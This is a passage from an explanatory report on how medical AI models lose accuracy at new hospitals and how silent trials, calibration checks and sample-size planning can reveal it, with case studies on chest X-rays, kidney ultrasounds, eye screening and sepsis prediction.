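Part of the software's gap for pneumothorax may come from its threshold. The Melbourne software had an AUC of 0.93 for pneumothorax, so it ranked patients well. But its threshold was so high that it missed 104 of the 171 patients who had the condition, while raising two false alarms among the 1,229 who didn't. In the bell-curve model, a threshold that balanced the two errors would catch about 85% of the patients with pneumothorax and raise false alarms in about 15% of the others.

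Using CT as the reference standard also lowers the measured sensitivity, because CT shows small pockets of air that no reader could find on an X-ray. Studies that rely on experts' readings of the same X-ray never count those as misses. Gipson and colleagues cite a pooled sensitivity of 70% for pneumothorax from ten studies, and think the difference in reference standard explains much of the gap between that figure and their 39%.

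Patient selection could have inflated the Turkish study's figures. Only patients who had a CT within four hours were eligible, and the emergency doctors could already see the software's results when they decided whom to scan. If the software and the doctor both missed a pneumothorax, the patient may never have had a CT, and the miss would not appear in the data. Damar and Yaman acknowledge this. They did not grade the quality of the X-rays, so they could not check whether the software did worse on rotated or underexposed ones. They also excluded 19 patients for whom the software had returned no result, and concede that such failures may not be random. In Melbourne, the software could not process four of the 1,404 X-rays.

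Both studies are more informative than most work in this field. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in emergency trauma perioperative management*, reviewed 74 articles on trauma care. They found few prospective trials, and models often performed worse in outside tests, with losses ranging from about 3% for one model that predicts deaths to larger falls in distant populations. They also cite a model that predicted death in more than six million patients with an AUC of 0.997 but had never been tested on independent data, and they regard figures like that as a warning sign of flawed methods. They want researchers to report sensitivity at a threshold fixed in advance instead of relying on the AUC. The Melbourne result, with its AUC of 0.93 and sensitivity of 39%, supports that recommendation.

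### Emergency skin photographs

In the test closest to this report's cellulitis example, Lee, Kim and colleagues (*Classification Performance of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Common Skin Lesions*, November 2026) trained a network on 6,000 photographs from two Korean emergency departments and tested it on 100 from a third. Staff had taken the photographs on their own phones during ordinary care, with no rules about light or distance. The network classified each photograph as urticaria (hives), herpes zoster (shingles) or cellulitis. It was right on 96 of the 100, close to its 98% (586 of 600) in internal validation.

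The network performed almost as well at a different hospital, with different phones and staff, but the photographs it received were not the ones an emergency department would send. The investigators kept only pictures with the lesion in the centre and clearly in focus. They then displayed each one on a screen and captured a small square around the lesion, which was all the network received. They had retrieved the pictures by diagnosis, and the paper does not mention any step to stop the person framing the square from knowing the diagnosis. The training photographs had been selected and cropped in the same way, so the test measured transfer between two collections of similarly prepared images.

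Formal exclusions are the easiest to allow for. The third hospital supplied 107 photographs, and the investigators removed seven for poor quality, because the lesion was not properly visible or nobody had confirmed the diagnosis. If the network had failed on all seven, its accuracy would have been 96 of 107, or 90%. If it had been right on all seven, its accuracy would have been 103 of 107, or 96%. Readers can do the same calculation for any study that reports how many images it dropped, but it does not cover pictures that staff deleted on the spot or never took.

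Every patient in the test had one of the three diagnoses, confirmed by a dermatologist. This excluded a larger group, patients with other skin complaints, whom the researchers did not count. The network must label every picture as urticaria, zoster or cellulitis, so it could not have correctly diagnosed the woman with failing leg veins in the first section. If 20 such patients had joined the 100 in the test, the network would have misdiagnosed all of them, and its accuracy would have fallen to 80%. In the actual test, 15 of the 17 patients whom the network labelled as having cellulitis did have it. If it had also given that label to half of the 20 added patients, only 15 of 27 would have had it.

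The network's three probabilities add up to 1 whatever the picture shows, so they offer only partial protection against errors. For 84 of the 100 photographs, the network gave its chosen diagnosis a probability that rounds to 1.00, and it was right on 83 of them. The exception was a patient with shingles whom it labelled as having hives. Sending every photograph with a probability below 0.80 to a doctor would have caught two of the four errors. A cut-off of 0.99 would have caught three, but no cut-off would have caught the shingles case.

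Three emergency specialists who classified the same 100 pictures without help were right on 95% to 99%. The pictures were therefore good enough for experienced people to classify nearly all of them correctly, and the network's 96% is a score on easy material. Triage nurses were right on 73% to 75% without help and on 97% when they could see the network's answer, which is promising for staff with little training in skin disease. Lee and colleagues still say that nobody should use the network on its own to sort patients, and they plan a study that adds an "other" category and common look-alikes.

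### Language models and unedited charts

Written records can be tidied in the same way. Researchers often test language models, programs that answer questions in ordinary text, on published case summaries in which a doctor has already picked the relevant facts and resolved the contradictions. An emergency chart, by contrast, contains copied notes, abbreviations, irrelevant normal results and a triage nurse's first guess.

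Two studies compared models with doctors on cases drawn from hospital records and reached opposite results. Hager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models in clinical decision-making*, built 2,400 cases from a Boston hospital's records of patients with one of four abdominal conditions. The models diagnosed these patients less accurately than doctors did, and their answers changed with the amount and order of the information they received. Brodeur and colleagues (2025), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, gave OpenAI's o1 the uncleaned records of 76 emergency patients. With only the information available at triage, the model named the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, in about two-thirds of cases, compared with about half for two experienced doctors.

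This contrast probably reflects differences between the models more than differences between the charts, since Hager and colleagues tested an older and much weaker generation. Developers have since replaced o1 too. Neither study tested a model on both the raw chart and a tidied summary of the same patient, so neither measured how much untidy records lower performance. A model may also score well on a raw chart by repeating the diagnosis the doctor already suspected, though this is less likely at triage, when the record contains little of the doctor's thinking.

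### Separating the causes of a drop

Radiology AI's *Exploring Model Generalizability* lists differences in patients, equipment, imaging protocols and processing as causes of dataset shift. Wrong labels and a decision threshold that doesn't suit the new data can also lower measured accuracy. Only some of these problems are faults in the records, but a test on another hospital's data measures the combined drop in accuracy from all of them.

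Differences in prevalence are the easiest to account for, because researchers can compare sensitivity and specificity, which do not depend on prevalence, instead of the positive predictive value. In the Turkish X-ray study, 11% of the patients had pulmonary oedema, and 62% of the patients the software flagged for it had it. With a prevalence of 2%, the positive predictive value would be about 22%.

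The effect of patient mix is harder to remove. When Rafferty and Rajan tested the Spanish network on Spanish images, its AUC was 0.97 for patients aged 40 to 64 and 0.68 for those under 40. The younger group had only about 130 test images, but a gap that wide means that a hospital with younger patients could get a much lower AUC even if its X-rays were faultless.

This example shows how the causes combine. Suppose the cellulitis model from the statistics section, which had an AUC of 0.92, is tested at a second hospital where 10% of patients have cellulitis. These patients have milder infections, so their mean score is 1.7 instead of 2. Hurried photography adds random error with a variance of 0.5. The researchers take the diagnoses from codes with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. They measure an AUC of 0.72, then correct for one cause at a time.

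| Test at the second hospital | AUC |
|---|---|
| Scored against the hospital's codes | 0.72 |
| Scored against correct diagnoses | 0.84 |
| Correct diagnoses and careful photographs | 0.89 |
| Correct diagnoses, careful photographs and the original mix of severity | 0.92 |

Poor photographs account for about a quarter of the drop. More than half comes from wrong codes in the test data, for patients the model had classified correctly. These shares would change slightly if the researchers made the corrections in a different order.

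Each correction needs its own evidence. For the labels, experts re-diagnose a random sample of patients from the full charts, without seeing the model's output. For severity, researchers compare patients of the same severity at both hospitals, or weight the outside patients so that the two groups match. Either method works only if both hospitals recorded severity. The photographs are the most difficult, because nobody can retake a picture of a leg that has since healed. Researchers can instead use one of the two designs described earlier, sorting the old pictures by quality or photographing new patients twice.

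The threshold needs a separate check because a uniform shift in the scores doesn't change any AUC in the table. If dim light at the second hospital also lowers every score by 0.4, sensitivity and specificity against correct diagnoses are 60% and 87% at the old threshold of 1. Lowering the threshold to 0.45 brings both to 76%, but a new threshold cannot recover the rest of the drop from the original 84%.

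Researchers can also train a second model at the outside hospital and use its score as a benchmark. In the chest X-ray table, the network trained in Spain had an AUC of 0.94 at home and 0.65 at Stanford, a loss of 0.30 before rounding. A network trained at Stanford reached 0.85 there. About 0.10 of the loss therefore reflects images or labels that are harder for any network of this design, and about 0.20 reflects the Spanish network's failure to transfer. The benchmark can be too high, since part of the local network's 0.85 may come from shortcuts that work only at Stanford.

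Doctors' accuracy can also serve as a benchmark if the same doctors read images from both hospitals. An older review, reported by Radiology Business, found that internal tests overstated the accuracy of both health professionals and deep learning. If the doctors' accuracy falls as much as the model's, the outside images are probably harder or poorer, and replacing the model may not help. If only the model's accuracy falls, the information is still in the images and the model is failing to use it.

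## Silent trials and systems in clinical use

A silent trial tests a model on patients as they arrive, whereas a retrospective test relies on records that somebody selected and prepared. Clinicians treat the patients as usual without seeing the model's output, so its errors do not affect their care. Researchers also call this a shadow trial or a silent evaluation (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence, in context*).

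### How a silent trial works

Suppose a hospital wants to try the cellulitis model. Its engineers connect the software to the system that receives photographs from nurses' phones, and the researchers set the threshold in advance. When a nurse photographs a red leg, the software calculates a probability of cellulitis and stores it with the time, without showing it to the doctor. The doctor diagnoses and treats the patient as usual. Some weeks later the researchers look up each patient's final diagnosis and calculate the model's sensitivity, specificity and calibration.

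Live data can differ from archived data even when the patients are the same. An archived chart is finished, but when a model runs on a live chart, the white cell count may still be pending and the recorded diagnosis may be provisional. The model may then receive a blank for a value it had for nearly every patient during development. Live files also pass through different software on their way to the model, and any of it can change them.

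A silent trial uses the hospital's current phones, scanners and staff. It can also include blurred pictures that a nurse would delete a moment later, but only if the software receives pictures as the nurse takes them. If a researcher picks the pictures for the model, the trial misses the blurred ones, as an archive does.

McCradden and colleagues add that hospitals can use the silent period to choose thresholds and check that the software fits into the working day.

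### The Toronto kidney ultrasounds

Hydronephrosis is a swelling of one or both kidneys caused by poor drainage of urine. Most infants with it need no surgery, but some have an obstruction that requires it. Doctors usually tell the two groups apart with repeated ultrasound scans over several years. Some infants also have a nuclear scan, which involves a radioactive tracer, a needle in a vein and a bladder catheter. Researchers at the Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto built a neural network that estimates the probability of obstruction from two still ultrasound images of a kidney.

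Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) report in *The silent trial* that the archive held 1,643 kidney examinations from 294 patients, with repeat scans counted separately. The label was whether the child eventually had surgery. On a randomly chosen fifth of the archive, the network had an AUC of 0.90, a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 69%.

From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran the network on 523 new kidney examinations without showing the clinical team the results. The AUC was 0.50, and the network flagged all 523 kidneys, 387 of which were not obstructed.

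The new patients were younger, with a mean age of 35 weeks instead of 61, and more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right (42% against 36%). The pictures also looked different, even after the same cropping and brightness adjustment. The archived pictures were JPEG files, while the new ones were PNG files, which discard no detail.

They first gave the network each child's age and the side of the kidney as extra inputs. This barely raised the AUC and left sensitivity and specificity unchanged. Performance rose slightly when they blanked out either input, which suggests the additions were not helping much. Next they processed the new images the same way as the old ones, which did not solve the problem either. Finally they saved the processed images as JPEG files and loaded them again.

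| Test | Pictures only | With age and side added |
|---|---|---|
| Archive, held-out fifth | 0.90 | Not reported |
| First silent trial, PNG files | 0.50 | Slightly higher |
| First silent trial, saved again as JPEG | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Second silent trial | 0.92 | 0.91 |

Kwong and colleagues list age, side and file format together as the problems they corrected, but the table shows that file format accounted for nearly all of the loss. Age and side added 0.01 in one trial and subtracted 0.01 in the other. The second trial tested more than the format fix, because the researchers had by then retrained the network on data from both the archive and the first trial.

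They do not explain why saving the files again worked. The network may have relied on traces that JPEG compression leaves in an image. Or the software may have read the PNG files on a different numerical scale, giving the network values far outside its training range. Such values could make the network's output nearly constant, which would fit the result that it flagged every kidney. In either case, no test on the archive could have revealed the problem, because every archived image was a JPEG.

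The researchers also checked subgroups by sex, side, ultrasound machine and postal code. Sensitivity was above 90% in all of them. Specificity varied much more but stayed above 50%.

### Later tests of the Toronto model

The team then tested the model elsewhere. *The Hydronephrosis Severity Index guides paediatric antenatal hydronephrosis management* (October 2024) presents the results, which cover four large children's hospitals. *AI Tool Transforms Hydronephrosis Diagnosis* (Cincinnati Children's, 2024) gives a sensitivity of at least 90% and a specificity above 70%, including on patients from Stanford, Iowa and Philadelphia. It also gives "accuracy above 90%", which probably refers to sensitivity or the AUC, since a model with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity would be right about 72% of the time if 12% of the infants needed surgery.

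The article estimates that the index could cut nuclear scans by more than half among children who do not need surgery. It lists automatic selection of the ultrasound pictures as future work, so a person presumably still chose the two pictures for the network. The silent trials therefore tested the network on current patients and current files, but probably not on unselected images straight from the scanner.

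Surgery is also an inconsistent reference standard. *Longitudinal image-based prediction of surgical intervention in infants with hydronephrosis* (Khondker, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested whether several ultrasounds per child worked better than one, and found that they did not. Its patients came from three of the hospitals, and 12% had the operation in Toronto, 5% at Stanford and 67% in Philadelphia. The researchers suspect selection bias and different criteria for operating. A kidney that surgeons would operate on in one city may count as healthy in another, so the same prediction from an identical image would be scored as correct in one and wrong in the other. A model with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity would have a positive predictive value of about 14% at Stanford's rate of surgery and 86% at Philadelphia's.

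The Toronto trial was also not fully silent. Mandy Rickard, the nurse practitioner who runs the hydronephrosis clinic, oversaw the model too. According to SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care*, she learned to anticipate how it would classify a scan. Over three years, the share of children she sent for nuclear scans fell from 80% to 58%, with no other change to her practice. The data cover one clinician and no comparison group, so other causes are possible. If the model did influence her, it may have spared children an unpleasant test, but it also weakened the trial, because her decisions helped determine who was investigated. The team recommends limiting such exposure, especially where one person provides most of the care.

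SickKids said the team was moving on to a clinical trial with informed consent, and Cincinnati Children's mentioned plans for a pilot in clinical use. Unlike a silent trial, those studies would show whether children do better when doctors can see a model's output.

### A kidney-disease risk model at Stanford

Morse, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Approaches for a Pediatric Chronic Kidney Disease Machine Learning Model*, ran a model silently at Stanford's children's hospital. Unlike a diagnostic model, it predicts future disease. It estimates the risk that a child who had a sudden kidney injury in hospital will develop chronic kidney disease 3 to 12 months later, so that kidney specialists can see the children most at risk. The model is a logistic regression on 11 pieces of information from the chart, which the software expands into 75 inputs.

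The researchers trained the model on 4,879 admissions from 2014 to 2018, and it had an AUC of 0.76 on held-out data. They then ran it on 1,270 admissions from April to September 2019 and, after waiting a year for the outcomes, measured an AUC of 0.63.

Kidney injury affected 37.7% of the children in the archive but 19.1% of those in the silent run. Morse and colleagues think better prevention may explain part of the drop, because the hospital had joined a programme to reduce such injuries.

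Patient selection is another possible explanation. The archive included only children with at least two blood tests for kidney function in the follow-up period. Morse and colleagues state that they applied the same criteria to the silent run, yet 890 of its 1,270 admissions (70%) had too little follow-up data to establish the outcome. Nobody can know at discharge whether a child will return for blood tests. Doctors probably call children with injured kidneys back for tests more often, so an archive restricted to children who returned would have a higher rate of kidney injury than the wards.

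Waiting a year to discover that a model has deteriorated is unattractive, so the researchers also tried three warning signals that need no outcomes.

The researchers compared the average of each input in the archive and the silent run, measuring the difference in standard deviations. Of the 75 inputs, 66 differed significantly. They also trained a second model, called a membership model, to tell from the inputs which of the two datasets an admission came from. Its AUC was 0.71, compared with the 0.5 expected if the datasets were alike. The distribution of the risk scores had also shifted significantly.

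All three signals were available in October 2019, a year before the AUC. They correctly warned that this model was getting worse, but one such case cannot show how often they would raise an alarm about a model that still works. With thousands of patients, even a trivial difference between two datasets is statistically significant, and Morse and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not provide a threshold for action. The signals also cannot detect a change in the diagnosis itself. If a hospital began coding suspected cellulitis as confirmed, the photographs and the model's scores would not change.

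### What 75 silent evaluations measured

In *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, Tikhomirov, Semmler and colleagues (2026) screened 891 articles published from 2015 to 2025 and found 75 silent evaluations. Nearly all reported technical measures such as the AUC or predictive values. Far fewer reported checking the model's outputs against a clinical diagnosis made on site, and the thoroughness of those checks varied greatly.

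A silent trial can still take its labels from the routine record. If researchers score the cellulitis model against the emergency department's codes, the images are new but the labels still contain the same kinds of coding errors. The resulting AUC looks like stronger evidence than one from archived images, but it may have the same flaw.

Terminology and reporting also varied widely, and there are no formal guidelines for silent trials. McCradden leads the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials (CANAIRI), which is writing some, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*. She told mivision, an Australian eye-care magazine, that she would like silent trials to be mandatory. Such a rule would do little good if hospitals could comply without confirming any diagnoses.

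### Why the true diagnosis is hard to get

Some diagnoses take a long time to confirm. At Stanford, the definition of the disease required a year's wait. In Toronto, doctors follow infants for years, so a child who counts as healthy when a trial closes may still need surgery. *AI as an intervention* proposes measuring an earlier outcome that correlates with the outcome of interest. For cellulitis, this could be the dermatologist's opinion on day three instead of the patient's full course. The trial finishes sooner, but it then measures how well the model predicts the substitute outcome.

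The number of sick patients may also be small. Only 20 of the 1,270 Stanford admissions had confirmed chronic kidney disease. With 20 sick and 360 healthy children, a standard approximation puts the 95% confidence interval for the AUC of 0.63 at roughly 0.50 to 0.76, so the model may have become no better than chance or may have lost very little performance. Collecting 100 cases at the same rate would take more than two years of admissions, plus the year's wait, and the hospital could change its equipment in the meantime.

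The most deceptive problem is that doctors confirm diagnoses only in patients they investigate. In the table from the first section, the cellulitis model flagged 270 of 1,000 patients, 90 of them sick, and cleared 730, 10 of them sick. Suppose a dermatologist sees 80% of the flagged patients and 20% of the cleared ones. The doctors cannot see the model's output, but they worry about many of the same patients with red, inflamed legs.

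| | Cellulitis | No cellulitis |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and seen by a dermatologist | 72 | 144 |
| Cleared and seen by a dermatologist | 2 | 144 |

Among patients with a confirmed diagnosis, sensitivity is 72 of 74, or 97%, and specificity is 144 of 288, or 50%, while the true figures are 90% and 80%. Researchers who know what share of flagged and unflagged patients the dermatologist saw can correct these estimates by dividing the flagged counts by 0.8 and the unflagged counts by 0.2. Good referral aims to send sick patients to the dermatologist more often than healthy ones, and the correction fails if this happens among patients with the same model result.

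A better solution is to investigate a random sample of the patients everyone thought healthy, but this costs money and gives little information when missed cases are rare. If the dermatologist examined one in ten of the 730 cleared patients, the sample of 73 would contain, on average, one of the ten missed infections.

### Eye screening in Thailand and India

Few commercial systems have prospective evidence supporting them. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports on a study of the 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by early December 2025. The researchers could link only 2.5% of them to a registered prospective trial. Hospitals may run silent trials without registering them, so the share with some local testing is probably higher.

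Screening for diabetic retinopathy is the best-studied clinical use. Google's screening system had done well on archived photographs before the company introduced it in Thai clinics. Nurses there took the photographs, which an eye specialist might otherwise take weeks to read. In a 2020 human–computer interaction paper, Beede and colleagues described what they saw at 11 of these clinics.

The system's quality filter rejected 393 of 1,838 photographs (21%) in the first six months. Only two of the 11 clinics had a room that staff could darken, and in a bright room the pupil shrinks and lets in too little light for a good photograph. Nurses were frustrated when the software rejected photographs in which they could see the retina well enough themselves.

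A patient whose picture was rejected was supposed to see a specialist at another hospital, which could mean a day off work. The researchers changed the procedure so that a specialist first reviewed the picture and the patient's record. Uploads were also slow, and at one clinic a two-hour internet failure cut the number of patients screened that day from 200 to 100. A test on archived photographs doesn't measure these problems, because its pictures have already been taken, kept and uploaded.

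In 2022, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* a prospective study of 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites, where the system gave results on the spot. For sight-threatening retinopathy, its sensitivity was 91.4% and its specificity 95.4%. Thai retina specialists reading the photographs had a sensitivity of 84.8% and a similar specificity. The system remained accurate on the photographs it could grade, although the clinics' difficulties had made it awkward to use.

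The same software in India is the clearest case of a system keeping its accuracy after deployment. For a 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open*, Brant and colleagues took a random sample of about 1% of the patients screened at 45 sites from 2019 to 2023 and had American ophthalmologists regrade their photographs. The software's sensitivity for the most severe stages was 97.0% and its specificity 96.4%. In the developers' original 2016 test on archived photographs, the figures were 97.5% and 93.4% at the more sensitive of two settings. The comparison is rough because the 2016 test used a broader definition of disease, but there is no sign of a large drop in accuracy.

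Sampling patients at random avoids the problem of confirming diagnoses only in those whom doctors investigate, but some diagnoses still can't be confirmed. The ophthalmologists could grade the photographs of 3,941 of the 4,537 patients, and the published accuracy covers only those patients. The diagnoses of the other 596 (13%) are unknown, and in the earlier audits such patients were often the sickest.

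Other manufacturers handle poor images differently. *AI From hype to real world clinical value* (2026) describes a prospective study at several centres in which staff used eye drops to widen the pupils only when the first attempt failed. Most patients then had usable images, and the software's sensitivity and specificity were high. The drops widen the pupils as a dark room would, so they deal with one of the main faults in the Thai clinics.

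The evidence is thinner for many rival products. According to *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, the strongest published evidence for SELENA+ and Medios, two marketed eye-screening systems, is a silent prospective test. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases*, a review from August 2026, recommends monitoring after deployment and a plan for patients whose images cannot be graded.

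### The Epic sepsis model

Epic makes electronic record software that many US hospitals use. One of its optional features scored patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the feature before independent researchers had published a large test of it.

In a 2021 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Wong and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 admissions at the University of Michigan's hospital. The AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised an alert in 18% of admissions but missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. About one alert in eight was correct. Kwong and colleagues cite this as an example of what happens when hospitals adopt a model without rigorous outside testing.

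Part of the gap is probably due to differences in labels, since Epic had defined sepsis largely from billing codes and Wong and colleagues used clinical criteria. The model's inputs also included whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics, a shortcut like the chest tube in the pneumothorax example.

In *NEJM AI* in 2024, Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, tested how much the original model's performance depended on what doctors had already done. The model had an AUC of 0.62 when they counted all its scores up to the point where a patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, the usual first test for a serious infection, the AUC was 0.47, so the model did no better than chance before doctors suspected an infection.

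Epic disputed the 2021 study, arguing that hospitals needed to tune the model first. In 2022 it released a new version that relies less on antibiotic orders, uses a more widely accepted definition of sepsis and is meant to train on each hospital's own records. The figures above apply only to the older version.

### The Beijing eye clinic

A Beijing team designed an eye clinic around AI, whereas most hospitals add AI to existing procedures. The team published the first results in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 (Yan and colleagues). *China Just Let AI Run an Eye Clinic. Here's What Happened* (Nield, 2026) describes AI tools for every step from the questions before a visit to the follow-up afterwards, with human doctors still in charge. The clinic began using the system in November 2025, according to *Chinese Clinic Uses AI on Real Ophthalmology Patients* (Parker, 2026).

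The system at first did poorly at detecting eye diseases such as glaucoma in scans. It had been trained on almost 27,000 lower-quality images with incomplete labels. Ophthalmologists then supplied 1,426 sharp, carefully labeled images, which improved the system more than the much larger set had and raised its AUC above 0.93.

This is striking support for the idea that a small clean dataset can beat a large dirty one, but the new images were both sharper and better labelled, and either improvement might have produced most of the gain. The news reports also do not make clear whether the new images replaced the old ones or were added to them, or how good the test images were. Given Liu and colleagues' findings on matching training and test images, an AUC measured on sharp images might not hold for the clinic's ordinary ones.

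The clinic also had trouble getting staff to use the AI. Five months after the launch, they used it in 41 of the month's 1,113 examinations (4%). The team then reduced the clicks and typing, and the next month staff used it in 259 of 1,126 (23%). Parker notes that the timing alone does not prove the simpler software caused the whole increase.

Low use also makes a deployed system harder to evaluate. If staff open the software for 4% of examinations, they are unlikely to pick those patients at random. They may use it when a case is puzzling, or when the scan is clear and they have time. The model's accuracy on those patients could differ greatly from its accuracy on everyone else. A silent trial avoids this problem because the software runs on every eligible patient.

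## How to test a model before clinical use

A silent trial takes months, and a hospital can use quicker checks to reject a bad model before starting one. If the emergency department in the running example wanted to use the cellulitis model, the hospital would carry out the steps in the table in the order listed.

| Step | Failure it can reveal | Failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare local records with the training records | A new file format, an unfamiliar phone, an input the hospital does not record | A difference nobody thought to compare |
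| Fix the pass marks | Staff explaining away a poor result afterwards | A model that passes but does not help patients |
| Enrol consecutive patients and keep every recording | High accuracy that came from selected pictures | Changes after enrolment ends |
| Report accuracy by quality level and device | A weakness that the average hides | A weakness in a group with few sick patients |
| Run stress tests and shortcut checks | Fragility to a known fault, reliance on the type of machine | Faults nobody simulated |
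| Check calibration and the threshold | Scores that run too high or too low locally | Errors in the local diagnoses |
| Run a silent trial | Faults in the live connection | Doctors ignoring correct alerts or trusting wrong ones |

### Comparing records and fixing pass marks

Staff can compare local records with the training data without knowing any diagnoses. The hospital asks the manufacturer which cameras took the training pictures, how old the patients were, how the developers defined cellulitis and what share of the pictures they discarded. Staff then collect the same facts about recent local records. About 150 records are enough for a first look. If 2% of the department's pictures come from one phone model, a random sample of 149 has a 95% chance of including at least one of those pictures. Engineers should also follow a few files from the phone to the diagnostic model, because the Toronto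 kidney network failed over a file format.

Finding that a model's inputs have changed does not show whether the change affects its accuracy. At Stanford's children's hospital, 66 of the kidney-disease model's 75 inputs had changed, but the researchers had to wait a year to learn how much accuracy it had lost.

The hospital should write down its pass marks before anyone sees a result. How good the model must be depends on how many false alarms doctors will accept for each case found. In the statistics section's example, the model flagged 84 patients with cellulitis and 143 without it per 1,000 when the photographs were clean, and 76 and 216 when they were noisy. If doctors accept nine false alarms per case, each false alarm cancels out a ninth of a case found. The model's net benefit is then 84 − 143/9 = 68 cases per 1,000 patients on clean photographs and 52 on noisy ones. Flagging nobody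 and flagging everybody both have a net benefit of zero, so the model is useful either way. If doctors accept only two false alarms per case, the model's net benefit is 12.5 on clean photographs and −32 on noisy ones, so a hospital with noisy photographs would do better to flag nobody.

A pass mark must also allow for chance. For example, the hospital might require the whole 95% confidence interval for sensitivity to lie above 80%. With 139 sick patients, the model would then have to flag at least 121. A model with a true sensitivity of 90% would pass about nine times in ten, and one with a true sensitivity of 80% would pass about one time in 40.

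The plan must also specify how to count ungradable photographs, since that choice alone changed sensitivity from 72% to 92% in the earlier example. It should also list the few subgroups in which a failure would matter. If the hospital checks 15 combinations of phone and picture quality, a sound model with a 5% chance of failing each one by bad luck has a 54% chance of failing at least one.

### Testing on consecutive patients

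The hospital should enrol every patient who arrives with a red, swollen patch of skin. Choosing patients by their final diagnosis would leave out the unusual ones, as in the Korean test of emergency skin photographs. Nurses should save every photograph, including the blurred ones they would normally delete, and list the patients they did not photograph. A dermatologist who has not seen the model's output should then confirm the diagnosis for everyone, or for a random sample. Nurses may take more care when they know someone is counting the blurred pictures, so enrolment should include nights and weekends and last long enough for them to return to their usual habits.

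Someone who knows neither the diagnosis nor the model's answer grades each photograph as good, poor or ungradable. If a model finds 95% of cases in good photographs and 70% in poor ones, and a fifth of the sick patients have poor photographs, its overall sensitivity is 90%. A hospital that knew only the overall figure would have no reason to retake poor photographs. Separate results for each phone can show whether most of the missed cases come from one phone, but the phone may not be the cause, because its patients may also be older or sicker.

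The stress tests should imitate the faults that are common in the department's saved pictures. One useful test requires no diagnosis. A nurse photographs the same leg twice, once as usual and once in better light. If the model flags only one of the pictures, one of its answers must be wrong. If that happens with 10 of 100 patients, the model is wrong on at least 10 of the 200 pictures. The true error rate could be much higher, because the test misses cases where the model gives the same wrong answer twice. The shortcut checks described earlier, such as scoring each machine separately, should also be done at this stage.

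Checking calibration does require local diagnoses. If the model's probabilities add up to 100 cases and dermatologists confirm 139, the model underestimates the number of cases by 28%. The usual repair finds two numbers, *a* and *b*, such that

new log-odds = *a* + *b* × old log-odds.

Changing *a* corrects a uniform shift, and changing *b* corrects the calibration slope. As long as *b* is positive, these changes cannot recover AUC lost to noise. If the local diagnoses are emergency codes, the changes also build the coders' mistakes into the new probabilities.

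Small samples are unreliable for choosing a threshold. A threshold that flags 18 of 20 local patients with cellulitis could have a true sensitivity from about 70% to 97%. After choosing a threshold, the hospital must check it on other patients, because a threshold tends to perform better on the patients used to choose it. Some commercial products display only a yes or a no, so the manufacturer has to change the threshold.

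A silent trial comes last because it needs a working connection to the hospital's systems. The hospital can save time by enrolling its consecutive patients through that connection and using the same group for both purposes.

### How many patients a test needs

The number of sick patients usually decides how large a test must be. To estimate a proportion *p* to within a margin *d* with 95% confidence, the test needs about

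*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

patients. For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or 139 patients with the disease. If 10% of patients have the disease, the hospital has to enrol 1,390. To get the same precision among the 20% of patients with poor recordings, it has to enrol 6,950.

| What the hospital wants to estimate | Patients needed for the estimate | Patients to enrol |
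|---|---|---|
| Specificity of 80%, within 5 points | 246 healthy | 274 |
| Sensitivity of 90%, within 5 points | 139 sick | 1,390 |
| Sensitivity of 90% on poor recordings, within 5 points | 139 sick | 6,950 |
| Sensitivity of 70% on poor recordings, within 10 points | 81 sick | 4,050 |
| Sensitivity of 70% on poor recordings, within 5 points | 323 sick | 16,150 |

The last two rows are probably more realistic than the third, because a model is unlikely to do as well on poor recordings as on good ones. Sensitivity near 70% takes more patients to measure than sensitivity near 90%.

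These figures are also averages, so a hospital that enrols 1,390 patients has roughly an even chance of finding fewer than 139 with the disease. To be 90% sure of finding at least 139, it would need to enrol about 1,540.

A test of 1,390 patients would include only about 28 sick patients with poor photographs, too few to measure the model's sensitivity in this group precisely. If the model flagged 25 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from 73% to 96%, so the hospital could not tell whether the model was excellent or missed a quarter of these patients.

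The calculation assumes that sick and healthy patients are equally likely to have a poor recording, but in several of the eye studies they were not. If 40% of the sick patients had poor recordings, the hospital would need 348 sick patients and therefore 3,480 patients in all, about half the original number.

To test whether a model does worse on poor recordings than on good ones, a hospital needs enough sick patients in both groups. If a fifth of its recordings are poor, it needs about 143 sick patients with poor recordings and 572 with good ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% on good recordings to 80% on poor ones. If one patient in ten is sick, that means enrolling about 7,150 patients.

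### What a small hospital can do

A department that sees three patients a day with red, swollen skin would take more than six years to enrol 6,950 of them, but it can still find out with fewer patients whether the model performs very poorly.

The quickest check is to compare how often the model flags new patients with the rate expected from its archive results. This takes about 20 patients and doesn't require their diagnoses. The Toronto network flagged all 523 kidneys in its trial, but it would have flagged about half if it had performed as it did on the archive. At that rate, the chance of flagging 20 in a row would have been less than one in a million, so 20 consecutive flags would have been enough reason to stop the trial and look for the fault.

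The next check needs 20 patients who have the disease, which means testing about 200 patients if prevalence is 10%. Suppose the hospital stops if the model misses six or more of the 20. A model with 90% sensitivity would fail by chance about 1% of the time, one with 80% sensitivity would fail 20% of the time, and one with 60% sensitivity would fail 87% of the time. The check therefore usually detects a large loss of sensitivity but misses a moderate one.

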